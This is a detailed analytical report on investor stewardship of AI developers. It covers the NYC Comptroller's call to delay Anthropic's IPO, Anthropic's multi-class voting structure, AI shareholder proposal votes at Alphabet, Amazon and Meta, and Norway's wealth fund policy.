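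Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Levine answered that a company should be just as cautious about when it goes public, according to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026).

As reported, Levine did not specify what would count as "resolved", which could mean one outside audit or a solution to problems that no AI company has solved. Anthropic could therefore point to any new safety measure as progress. It would have been harder for Anthropic to put him off if he had asked for something specific, such as a named outside evaluator with the right to publish its findings before the sale.

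Months earlier, in a February interview, *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026), Levine had said he planned to use the funds' assets to press American companies directly, through outside managers and alongside state treasurers. He had just asked Palantir, a data-analysis company, for an independent human rights inquiry. The Anthropic letter carried little of the antitrust risk in the Texas coal case, because he asked one company to delay a share sale rather than asking competitors to delay their products.

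### The financial argument

Levine warned that a catastrophic safety failure after the flotation could badly damage Anthropic's share price. The city funds' existing holdings were barely exposed to such a fall. Their exposure to Anthropic, through private markets, was under $10 million, or less than $1 in every $33,000 of their assets. A 0.01 percent fall in their total assets would cost them $33 million, more than three times what they would lose if Anthropic became worthless.

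The warning makes more sense for shares the funds might buy later. Levine expected they could become long-term holders, according to *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper البيان. Any fund that tracks an index would have to buy Anthropic shares once the company joined that index. If the city funds came to hold $1 billion of Anthropic shares and an accident halved the price, they would lose $500 million.

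But a pause alone would not prevent the accident, because Anthropic can train and release models whether or not its shares trade. An accident that disabled banks or power companies would still hurt the funds' other holdings. The pause was more useful as a bargaining tool, since a company most wants investors' goodwill just before it asks them for money.

Anthropic could have afforded to wait a few months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), reports that it had $131 billion on hand, and Zinner puts the contractual payments due in the year after 30 September at about $70.7 billion. A long delay would have been harder, because commitments over later years, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, bring the total to roughly $900 billion. Waiting could also have let OpenAI, its main rival, list first. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially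 for a flotation on 1 June after months of manoeuvring against OpenAI.

### What changed before the listing

On 15 October, the day after the letter, Anthropic announced that it would give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-level access" to assess the risks of its models. This was a real concession to outside testing, but Levine probably did not cause it. One day is very little time to negotiate such access, and Amodei had already proposed in September that leading laboratories admit outside auditors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the proposal, and 金融界 describes the METR arrangement as a first step in keeping Amodei's promise.

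By 16 October Anthropic had made contact with Levine, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). The talks evidently did not satisfy him. In early November he again called on Anthropic to deal with safety and governance before floating, and warned that the flotation would weaken shareholders' rights.

On 26 October, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document American companies file with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The company disclosed that it might slow or stop development if it concluded that the risks of continuing exceeded the available safeguards, so the decision remains Anthropic's. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

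SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, first urged Morgan Stanley, one of the underwriters, to postpone the flotation. Underwriters buy the new shares, resell them to investors and share legal liability for the prospectus, so they have their own reasons to worry about undisclosed risks. On 10 November, SOC published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. Morgan Stanley stayed on as one of the two lead managers.

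Demand for the shares grew in the final days. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, described a planned sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million at $83. This raised the value of the offering by a third, from about $61 billion at the middle of the price range to $81 billion. Including the underwriters' extra shares, public investors paid $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026), and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock.

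The city funds would have had little effect on a sale of that size by refusing to buy. If they had planned to invest 0.5 percent of their assets, they would have withheld $1.65 billion, less than 2 percent of what the public paid. The amendment also described the company's share classes in almost the same words as the October filing, so Levine's warnings had not changed who would control the votes.

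### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes, of which the public could buy one.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
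| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of three of the seven directors. Issuing more Class A shares cannot dilute Class F's vote. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, Class F has about 10.04 billion votes, and if Anthropic issues another billion, that rises to about 11.04 billion. A fund that owned 1 percent of Class A would have just under 0.5 percent of the general vote. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

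Class F ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Class A holders would then decide the general votes.

The trust elects the other four directors through its single Class T share, which has no expiry date. Anthropic created the trust to help balance profit against the company's public purpose, and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Four of the five trustee seats were filled at the flotation, by Neil Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard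 physicist. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their power lies mainly in choosing directors. Mowshowitz judges the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Class E shares give employees a limited say in how power moves between these groups. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), employees vote these shares on specified protections, and the shares pay them nothing. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Public shareholders would have no part in that decision. Employees could defend a cautious board, though many also own ordinary shares and would gain from faster growth.

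### A safety proposal put to the vote

Suppose a public fund proposes that outside testers examine every new Anthropic model before release, and every Class A holder outside the founding group votes in favour. The seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion in all. Suppose, for illustration, that this is 15 percent of the class and that the founders vote those shares and Class F against the proposal. Class A carries 49.9 percent of the general vote, and the outside holders have 85 percent of that, or 42.4 percent. The proposal fails with 57.6 percent against it, although its independent support (the share in favour, excluding insiders' votes) is 100 percent.

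The reported figure would probably be even lower, because some shareholders never vote. If holders of a fifth of the outside shares did not vote and the rest all backed the proposal, support would fall to about 37 percent.

Now suppose three founders support the proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. No majority can decide how to vote the Class F shares, so the founders' company must divide those votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If the founders' own Class A votes split the same way as the founders, about 93 percent of the Class A votes, and therefore of the Class F votes, are in favour, and the proposal passes.

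To pass the proposal, outside shareholders need at least four of the seven founders to support it or abstain. Privately persuading a few founders could therefore matter more than winning over another thousand shareholders. Even if it passed, an advisory proposal would not bind the board, and the trust would still choose four of the seven directors. Shareholders who wanted to punish the board could vote against the three directors on their ballot, but the founders, if united, could re-elect all three.

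The SEC's current rule also requires at least a year's ownership, so a fund that bought at the flotation could not file a shareholder proposal until late November 2027, in time for the 2028 annual meeting at the earliest. By then the SEC may have abolished the rule.

### Whom the founders can outvote

Supporters of founder control believe it protects safety. An investor who wants quicker returns might press Anthropic to release a model early, or campaign against directors who held one back, but the founders can ignore that campaign. Popular AI similarly argues that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster financial returns. Such demands are plausible, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while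 it burns billions of dollars.

The founders can also ignore investors who want more safety, such as Levine. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company intended the extra votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholder pressure. This insulation applies to pressure for caution as well as pressure for speed.

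Whether it makes Anthropic safer depends on whether the founders are more cautious than the other shareholders, which may vary by request. The founders are probably more willing to delay a model, since Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown, while investors paid more than the planned price for a fast-growing company. But disclosure and outside testing cost a company little, and large institutions have jointly asked for disclosure, so a majority of outside shareholders might well support more of both than the founders want.

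The founders' caution also has limits. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The founders have less to gain personally from rushing than their voting power suggests. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and they would keep control through Class F even after giving away 98 percent. But with a smaller stake, they would also lose less money if the share price collapsed.

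Public funds often ask companies with unequal voting rights to end them after about seven years. At Anthropic, that would give Class A holders control of general votes, perhaps just as the models became more dangerous, and most of those holders may want growth. Levine's two complaints, about safety and about weakened shareholder rights, could therefore call for opposite remedies. A fund that cares mainly about safety might do better to ask for trustees with more expertise in AI safety, or for a permanent right of access for outside testers.

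The evidence on returns does little to support funds' opposition to such structures. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies can insist on terms that weaker companies cannot get. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that floated in America had more than one class of shares.

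### What public funds gained from the listing

The flotation gave public funds some legal rights that matter for safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors fail to strike this balance, but only if those suing own enough stock. In a private company they need 2 percent of the shares. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake was worth about $19 billion. In a listed company they need either 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, which a medium-sized pension fund can easily hold.

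Such a case would be hard to win. The law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A fund would have a better chance if the directors had never considered a serious danger than if they had discussed it and chosen to release the model.

Investors can also sue over misleading statements. If the registration statement contained an important falsehood, buyers who can trace their shares to the flotation need not prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. This gives the company a stronger financial reason to describe its safety practices accurately than a private company has when it writes a blog post. But these suits compensate investors after a loss, and a fund cannot use them to stop a model release.

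### Control of SpaceX and OpenAI

Elon Musk holds more than 80 percent of the votes at SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, so he can outvote all other shareholders combined. SpaceX has no group of seven that might deadlock and no trust that elects a majority of the directors. Norway's wealth fund held 0.05 percent of the company, compared with more than 1 percent of Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft.

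In May 2026, before SpaceX went public, Levine joined New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli and CalPERS head Marcie Frost in writing to the company's executives to object to its reported structure. In a press release, the NYC Comptroller (2026) called the structure the most favourable to management ever brought to American public markets at such a scale. The three represented more than $1 trillion in assets, over three times what Levine oversees alone. Musk still kept control, so Levine probably would not have won much more from Anthropic by bringing the same allies.

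OpenAI remains private. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors owned the rest. OpenAI has since sold more shares to private investors. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, which gives it more formal power over the board than Anthropic's trust has.

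OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A public fund that thinks OpenAI has broken this promise can complain to the attorneys general even if it owns no shares in the company.

OpenAI's flotation, which Fortune described in June 2026 as expected, could weaken that arrangement. One critic told the magazine that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Public funds are likely buyers, so they could tell the company and its banks beforehand that they would not expect a discount on the shares if OpenAI kept the safety terms. That would be more specific than a request to delay.

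### What private investors can get by contract

Before the flotation, holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Outside shareholders no longer control that seat. The director had more power under an earlier charter, which required Anthropic to get the approval of either that director or 61 percent of the board for certain matters listed in a confidential agreement.

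The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing private shareholders to approve founder control. Public investors could only accept the result or decline to buy. Fortune reports that, before the flotation, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, so private investors could also remove a safeguard.

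Suppliers that hold non-voting shares in Anthropic can still set conditions through contracts. Google may tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The chip company AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

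A sovereign wealth fund could use the same method for safety. It might promise $3 billion in three parts and pay each part only after an outside evaluator had tested the latest model and reported to the board. The company would lose money if it skipped the test, but it can ignore an advisory vote without losing anything. The fund could also ask to see test results under a confidentiality agreement. A listed company can share important unpublished information with a shareholder under such an agreement too, but the shareholder then generally cannot trade the company's shares until the information is public, and most large funds trade constantly.

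But a fund rarely supplies enough of the money to set terms. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan were among the significant investors in a $13 billion round that Anthropic (2025) announced in September 2025. The investment firm ICONIQ led the round, and the other investors included BlackRock funds, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs. If one investor had insisted on a safety condition, Anthropic could probably have sold that investor's portion to someone else. The round valued the company at $183 billion, less than a fifth of its valuation eight months later, so the investors had a strong financial reason to welcome a flotation.

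American state pension plans that hold AI companies through venture funds are in an even weaker position, because the venture firm negotiates with the company. A plan could ask the firm to seek outside testing or safety reports from any AI developer it backs. But the plan would have to ask when it commits money to the fund, possibly years before anyone knows which developers the fund will invest in.

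## Shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, 2024 to 2026

Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta voted on AI proposals every year from 2024 to 2026, whereas public funds cannot file a proposal at Anthropic until late 2027. Average support fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, one of the two main proxy advisers. These averages understate outside shareholders' support because they include the votes of the founders who control Alphabet and Meta, and because the mix of proposals changed from year to year.

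### What the proposals asked for

The three companies' shareholders voted on ten AI proposals in 2026, more than in any earlier year.

| Company | Request | Kind | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Report on meeting climate commitments as data centres grow | Disclosure | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on improper use of data in AI | Disclosure | 12.3% |
| Meta | Report on improper use of data in AI | Disclosure | 10.2% |
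| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Disclosure | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Report on climate goals and data-centre power | Disclosure | 7.4% |
| Meta | Report on climate commitments | Disclosure | 6.9% |
| Meta | Assessment of chatbots' effect on data protection | Disclosure | 6.6% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Board oversight | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | Disclosure | 1.5% |
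| Amazon | Advisory council on AI with a voice for workers | Oversight outside the board | 0.001% |

These results average 7.6 percent, so they are evidently the ten that Glass Lewis counted. None of the proposals asked for independent testing of advanced models or limits on development or release. None concerned people losing control of AI, or catastrophic misuse such as help with biological weapons. Proposals in 2024 and 2025 covered similar subjects, including targeted advertising, discrimination, deepfakes (realistic fake images and video), training data and data centres.

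The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, wrote the proposal on improper use of data, which appears in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The group asked Alphabet to report each year on the risks to the company and the public, what the company does about them, and how it measures whether that works. In support, it cited an Irish inquiry into one of Alphabet's models and a settlement over the tracking of people who browsed in private mode. A fund could ask the same three questions about loss of control with few changes to the wording.

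SHARE, a Canadian shareholder group acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, filed the proposal on Alphabet's audit committee. According to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the filers objected that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the charters of two board committees. Alphabet's board replied that it already had technical expertise and had created a risk and compliance committee that month.

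*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the vote, suggests that the proposal led Alphabet to create the committee. That seems unlikely, because the proposal includes a complaint about the October changes and so must have been written after them. The new committee met once in 2025, while the audit committee met thirteen times.

Asset managers and campaign groups filed most of the other proposals. At Alphabet, Trillium led the climate proposal, Vancity the misinformation proposal and Inspire Investing the water proposal. No American public fund was the lead filer of any of Alphabet's ten shareholder proposals. At Amazon, the campaign group As You Sow argued in *Vote Yes* (2026) that the company should explain how it would keep its climate promises while building data centres with a "massively growing energy demand".

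The proposal for an AI council at Amazon probably received only 0.001 percent of the vote because of when it was raised. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* lists four shareholder proposals on the printed ballot, none of them about an AI council, while Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* lists five that shareholders presented, including the council. Someone apparently raised it at the meeting itself, after nearly everyone had voted by proxy. Most investors therefore never had the chance to vote for it, though Glass Lewis treats the result as a sign that they are reluctant to override the board. Excluding this result, the 2026 average rises to 8.5 percent.

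### Support without the founders' votes

Alphabet and Meta both have dual-class shares. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its insider-held Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Meta's Class B shares also carry ten votes each. As a result, Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 52.9 percent of its votes at the time of the 2026 meeting, and Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8 percent of Meta's, by Glass Lewis's figures.

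In 2026, shareholders at Meta and Alphabet proposed giving every share one vote. The proposal won 26.5 percent of the vote at Meta and 31.2 percent at Alphabet. If Zuckerberg voted against it and every other Meta shareholder voted, the others cast 39.2 percent of the votes, and 68 percent of them (26.5 divided by 39.2) were in favor. The same calculation for Alphabet gives 66 percent.

But many shareholders do not vote, and founders almost always do. The official count in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows 4.96 billion votes for or against equal voting. Zuckerberg held 3.42 billion votes, or 69 percent of those cast, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's analysis of the count. The other shareholders cast 1.54 billion, of which 1.31 billion were in favour, so independent support was 85 percent. The simple calculation understates this support because three in ten independent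 votes were not cast, and it counts them as opposed.

This method assumes that Zuckerberg cast all his votes against the proposal. Meta does not publish how he voted, but votes in favour and abstentions together came to only 1.32 billion, so he must have cast most of his 3.42 billion votes against.

The estimate of independent support is less certain at Alphabet because insiders other than Page and Brin also own ten-vote shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates it at 96 percent, assuming that every Class B share voted with the board. Removing only Page's and Brin's votes gives 79 percent.

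| Proposal in 2026 | Reported support | Independent support if everyone had voted | Independent support from votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting, Meta | 26.5% | 68% | 85% |
| Equal voting, Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% | 79–96% |
| AI data, Meta | 10.2% | 26% | 33% |
| AI data, Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% | 31–38% |

Roughly a third of independent votes backed the proposal on AI data. Proposals for equal voting rights would have passed comfortably at both companies if the founders' votes had not counted.

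Shareholders made much the same request about data centres at all three companies, so the results can be used to check these estimates. Amazon, which has a single class of shares, reported support of 18.4 percent, more than twice the figure at Alphabet or Meta. Without the founders' votes, support was 22 percent at Meta and between 19 and 23 percent at Alphabet. Outside shareholders therefore supported the request at similar rates at all three companies, and founder control accounts for most of the difference in the published results.

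Companies could settle the matter by publishing vote results for each class of share. A proposal that Meta do so won 20.1 percent of all votes and about 65 percent of independent votes. In June 2026, pension funds and other investors formed a working group to write guidance on such disclosure (Professional Pensions, *Pension schemes form working group to tackle dual-class share disclosure*, 2026).

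### Why other counts show more support

The research firm Morningstar found much higher support than Glass Lewis did. IPE (2025) reports that the 15 AI proposals Morningstar studied, at eight American companies, averaged 30 percent "adjusted" support, which corrects for insiders' votes. The comparable figure for 400 environmental and social proposals in 2024 was 16 percent. Morningstar's sample ran from 2024 to May 2025, ending just before that year's meetings at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, so it leaves out the votes that lowered Glass Lewis's 2025 average to 9.8 percent.

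Majority Action, which campaigns for shareholders to hold boards to account, covers more companies and the whole 2025 season in *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). It counted 18 AI proposals. Eight won more than 20 percent of independent votes, and five of those won more than 30 percent.

ISS, the largest proxy adviser, also includes insiders' votes, so its figures are closer to Glass Lewis's. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* reports average support of 7.8 percent for AI proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 10.4 percent a year earlier. Shareholders filed 18 of these proposals, and companies put 13 to a vote.

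The ten proposals of 2026 average about 20 percent support if Zuckerberg's votes at Meta and all Class B votes at Alphabet are excluded. Six exceed 20 percent, but only the two on AI data exceed 30 percent. The average is below Morningstar's 30 percent, which suggests that independent support did decline, but by less than the fall from 21.4 to 7.6 percent implies. The comparison is rough because Morningstar's sample included companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Netflix.

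### What American public funds have done

Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest American public pension funds mentioned AI in its voting policy. They include California's CalPERS and CalSTRS and the largest New York funds. A fund without an AI policy can still vote for an AI proposal under its general rules on disclosure or human rights. But companies cannot tell from its voting policy what it expects of them on AI, and its staff have to judge each proposal afresh.

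San Francisco's and Vermont's funds were the first American public funds to add AI to their policies. Both want companies to disclose how the board oversees AI and keeps its directors informed. San Francisco's fund generally will not base a vote on AI oversight unless a failure has already caused material harm to shareholders, in which case it may vote against the directors responsible. Vermont's fund considers such votes case by case after shareholders have been harmed.

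That approach suits a data leak or a discrimination lawsuit, after which a company can improve, but not an accident so large that the fund mainly wants to prevent it. Both policies also consider only harm to the company's own shareholders, so an AI failure that mostly damaged banks or power companies might not lead to a vote against anyone.

Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, has a broader policy. It may oppose a director when AI has an "egregious social impact" and governance is inadequate, and it will consider supporting proposals on AI reporting, board oversight and misinformation. Majority Action attributes the difference partly to European and British law, which more clearly lets funds weigh social and environmental effects.

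CalSTRS, the California teachers' fund, has mostly relied on private talks. In 2025 it met executives of 18 public companies to learn how AI was affecting jobs in industries that employ many people, such as retail, restaurants and health care. It also spoke to regulators and electricity companies about coal plants that were staying open to supply data centres. Connecticut's fund has likewise asked companies how they use AI and how it affects jobs.

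CalSTRS held these talks with companies that use AI or power it, mainly to gather information. The talks are reasonable for a teachers' fund, since layoffs across retail and health care could affect the whole economy. But a restaurant chain cannot tell CalSTRS whether an AI developer would stop a dangerous release, so the fund would have to ask Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft similar questions.

Majority Action's survey covers policies and talks, but not how each public fund voted on particular proposals. Morningstar's research shows how the big asset managers voted, and these managers vote on behalf of many public funds. BlackRock supported one of the 15 proposals, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. A public fund that lets one of these three firms vote for it therefore probably opposed nearly all the proposals, whatever its trustees thought.

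### Amazon's exclusions and the SEC's withdrawal

Under the SEC's rule, a company can leave a proposal off its ballot only for certain reasons, such as that it concerns ordinary business or that state law does not allow it. In November 2025, the agency decided to stop reviewing most exclusions, citing limited resources and the extensive guidance already available, according to Baker Botts' *SEC to Defer to Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals*. Staff continued to answer questions about state law, but no others. Companies still had to notify the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before publishing the final ballot.

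The change mattered most at Amazon. In 2025, the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote over Amazon's objection. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. If staff had rejected its arguments as often as in 2025, about three of the seven would have gone to a vote. Alphabet filed only one exclusion notice in 2026, and Meta filed none.

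Across the market, companies omitted a slightly smaller share of environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. ISS counted 59 omitted out of 275, or 21 percent, compared with 111 of 482, or 23 percent. Patterson, Harrison and Kalb's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* notes that many companies let proposals go to a vote when they expected little support for them. That is a sensible choice for a company with a controlling founder, since a vote carries almost no risk for it and excluding the proposal could lead to a lawsuit.

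Filers whose proposals were excluded from the ballot could sue or oppose directors. Patterson and colleagues mention that one federal court ordered a company to include a proposal and that several other cases were settled. According to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other organisations urged Amazon shareholders to vote against four directors over the exclusions. Shareholders re-elected all four.

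In July 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the season a "proof of concept" for resolving disputes without much staff involvement, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Keel, May and colleagues explain in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that on 14 August the staff stopped answering exclusion requests altogether, including those about state law. A month later, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8.

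State funds with differing politics objected. *US state pension funds warn of proposal disruptions after SEC move* (Webb, 2026) reports concerns from funds in Florida, Wisconsin and Connecticut. Florida's government has campaigned against ESG investing, so the worry extends beyond funds that use proposals for social causes. Thomas DiNapoli, the trustee of New York State's pension fund, opposed abolishing the rule because it lets large investors raise financially significant risks directly with boards (*DiNapoli opposes SEC plan to end shareholder proposal rule*, 2026). *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts expect a court challenge, and that some investors fear states will compete to offer companies the weakest shareholder rights.

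Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal like the one for an AI council at Amazon at the company's meeting if state law and the bylaws allowed it, but the proposal would not appear on the company's proxy card. Under a second change that the SEC has proposed, management could use the proxies it holds to vote against such a proposal. McRitchie explains that shareholders could prevent this only by ticking a box to withhold that authority. The SEC (2026) argues that the change would give shareholders more control over how companies use their proxies, but many small investors would probably leave the box blank.

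The current rule already limits how often shareholders can resubmit a proposal. A company may exclude it if it won less than 5 percent after one vote in the past five years, less than 15 percent after two, or less than 25 percent after three or more. Founders' votes count in these percentages. At Meta's 2026 turnout, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed would need 48 percent of independent votes to reach 15 percent overall, and 80 percent to reach 25 percent.

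The proposal on AI data has gone to a vote twice at both companies and won less than 15 percent of the vote each time. Because the 15 percent threshold applies after two votes, both companies could exclude the proposal in 2027, although about a third of their independent votes supported it. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the proposal should qualify again at Alphabet that year, but that analysis mistakenly applies the threshold only after a third vote.

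### Why support was low

Poor drafting accounts for some of the weakest results but is probably not the main problem. Investors who want the board to oversee AI may still doubt that the audit committee should do it, and Glass Lewis notes concern that audit committees already have too much to do. Asset managers who opposed AI proposals often told Morningstar that the requests were too prescriptive. But European managers backed the same proposals 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 30 percent for American managers, and bad wording should have deterred both groups.

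The same managers also said that companies already disclosed enough or were managing the risks. Shareholders seem willing to oppose a board on pay and voting rights, where they have settled views, but much less willing to oppose it on how to manage a new technology. Meta's board opposed an annual vote on executive pay, but 87 percent of independent votes supported one. At Alphabet, an estimated 59 percent of votes outside Class B were against the pay programme or were abstentions.

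Investors began withdrawing support from ESG proposals before most of the AI proposals were made. Support for a proposal on plastic packaging at Amazon fell from 49 percent in 2022 to 13.5 percent in 2025, and support for one on warehouse safety fell from 44 to 22 percent, according to GeekWire (2025). Mishra suggests that some investors withdrew support because they feared political retaliation, while others changed their minds about the merits. This broader decline probably contributed to the fall in support for AI proposals between 2024 and 2025.

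It does not explain the further fall in 2026. Leaving out proposals from opponents of ESG, average support for environmental and social proposals rose slightly that year, from 14.3 to 15.2 percent. AI proposals fell mainly because the new ones were unpopular. Three that came back from 2025 hardly changed:

- Amazon's data-centre proposal went from 20.1 to 18.4 percent.
- The proposal on AI data went from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta.
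- At Alphabet, the same proposal went from 12.4 to 12.3 percent.

These three averaged 14.1 percent in 2025 and 13.6 percent in 2026. New requests on water, the audit committee and the workers' council won between zero and 4 percent, which pulled down the overall average.

These votes can't show whether shareholders are indifferent to the most serious dangers of AI, because the proposals didn't cover those dangers. An investor who voted against a report on water use may still want outsiders to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The policies of the largest public funds are better evidence of indifference, since a fund can adopt a policy on these dangers without waiting for a shareholder proposal.

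SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society, but the group's proposals for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle do not ask about safety. They ask how much revenue the companies earn from AI and how much they need to earn a competitive return. Pension funds with large holdings have a legitimate interest in the answers, and more of their fellow shareholders may support these proposals than would support a request about safety.

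A public fund that wanted a 2027 vote on independent testing would have to file its proposal by about 10 December 2026 at Amazon, 17 December at Meta and 25 December at Alphabet. These dates are estimates based on when the companies filed their 2026 proxy statements.

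## Norway's votes and talks with technology companies

Norway's wealth fund adopted a written AI policy in August 2023; the largest American public funds still don't have one. The fund also publishes its votes and most of its reasons for them, so anyone can compare its votes with the policy. In 2026 it backed two of the nine AI proposals on the printed ballots of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

### A mandate to earn returns

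Parliament and the finance ministry require Norway's central bank to seek the highest possible return for the fund after costs, at an acceptable level of risk, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*. Within that objective, the bank must invest responsibly. The ministry also requires it to base its responsible investment work on a long-term goal that companies reach net zero emissions, in line with the Paris Agreement.

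Norges Bank Investment Management describes no such goal for AI, so staff who want to press a developer on safety have to argue that doing so protects returns. They can still use the universal-owner argument, because the manager accepts that the fund's long-term return depends on sustainable economic and social development and on well-functioning markets.

The bank's Executive Board sets the principles for responsible investment, and the manager's stewardship staff apply them. In 2025 the portfolio managers who choose the shares also helped decide the votes at 613 companies, which made up 64 percent of the value of the fund's equities.

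Under its own rules, the manager does not coordinate votes with other investors, join coalitions aimed mainly at policymakers, or engage with members of parliament or foreign governments. Its conduct is therefore far from what Texas alleged against BlackRock. The rules also prevent the fund, an owner of 1 percent, from gaining influence over AI companies by agreeing with other shareholders to vote for outside testing or by asking Congress for a law on pacing AI development. It can still answer regulators' public consultations, and in 2025 it answered 34, on corporate reporting, governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature.

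Since 2021, the fund has announced its votes before each meeting, which gives other investors time to follow its lead. This is the nearest substitute for an alliance with them. Researchers in Lausanne are working with the fund to find out whether early announcements change the results of votes.

The fund may cast fewer votes than its stake would allow, because it earns income by lending shares and cannot vote those on loan. It always holds back some shares to vote at every meeting, and it can restrict lending before an important vote.

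### What the fund expects of AI developers

Nicolai Tangen, chief executive of the fund's manager, and Carine Smith Ihenacho, its head of governance, set out the fund's policy in *Responsible artificial intelligence*. The fund holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI, and expects them to have enough expertise for the job. It expects companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to give trusted outsiders, such as auditors or regulators, the information to verify them. Companies should also manage risks to people and society as well as to the business, keep humans in control, and have their systems independently verified and regularly audited.

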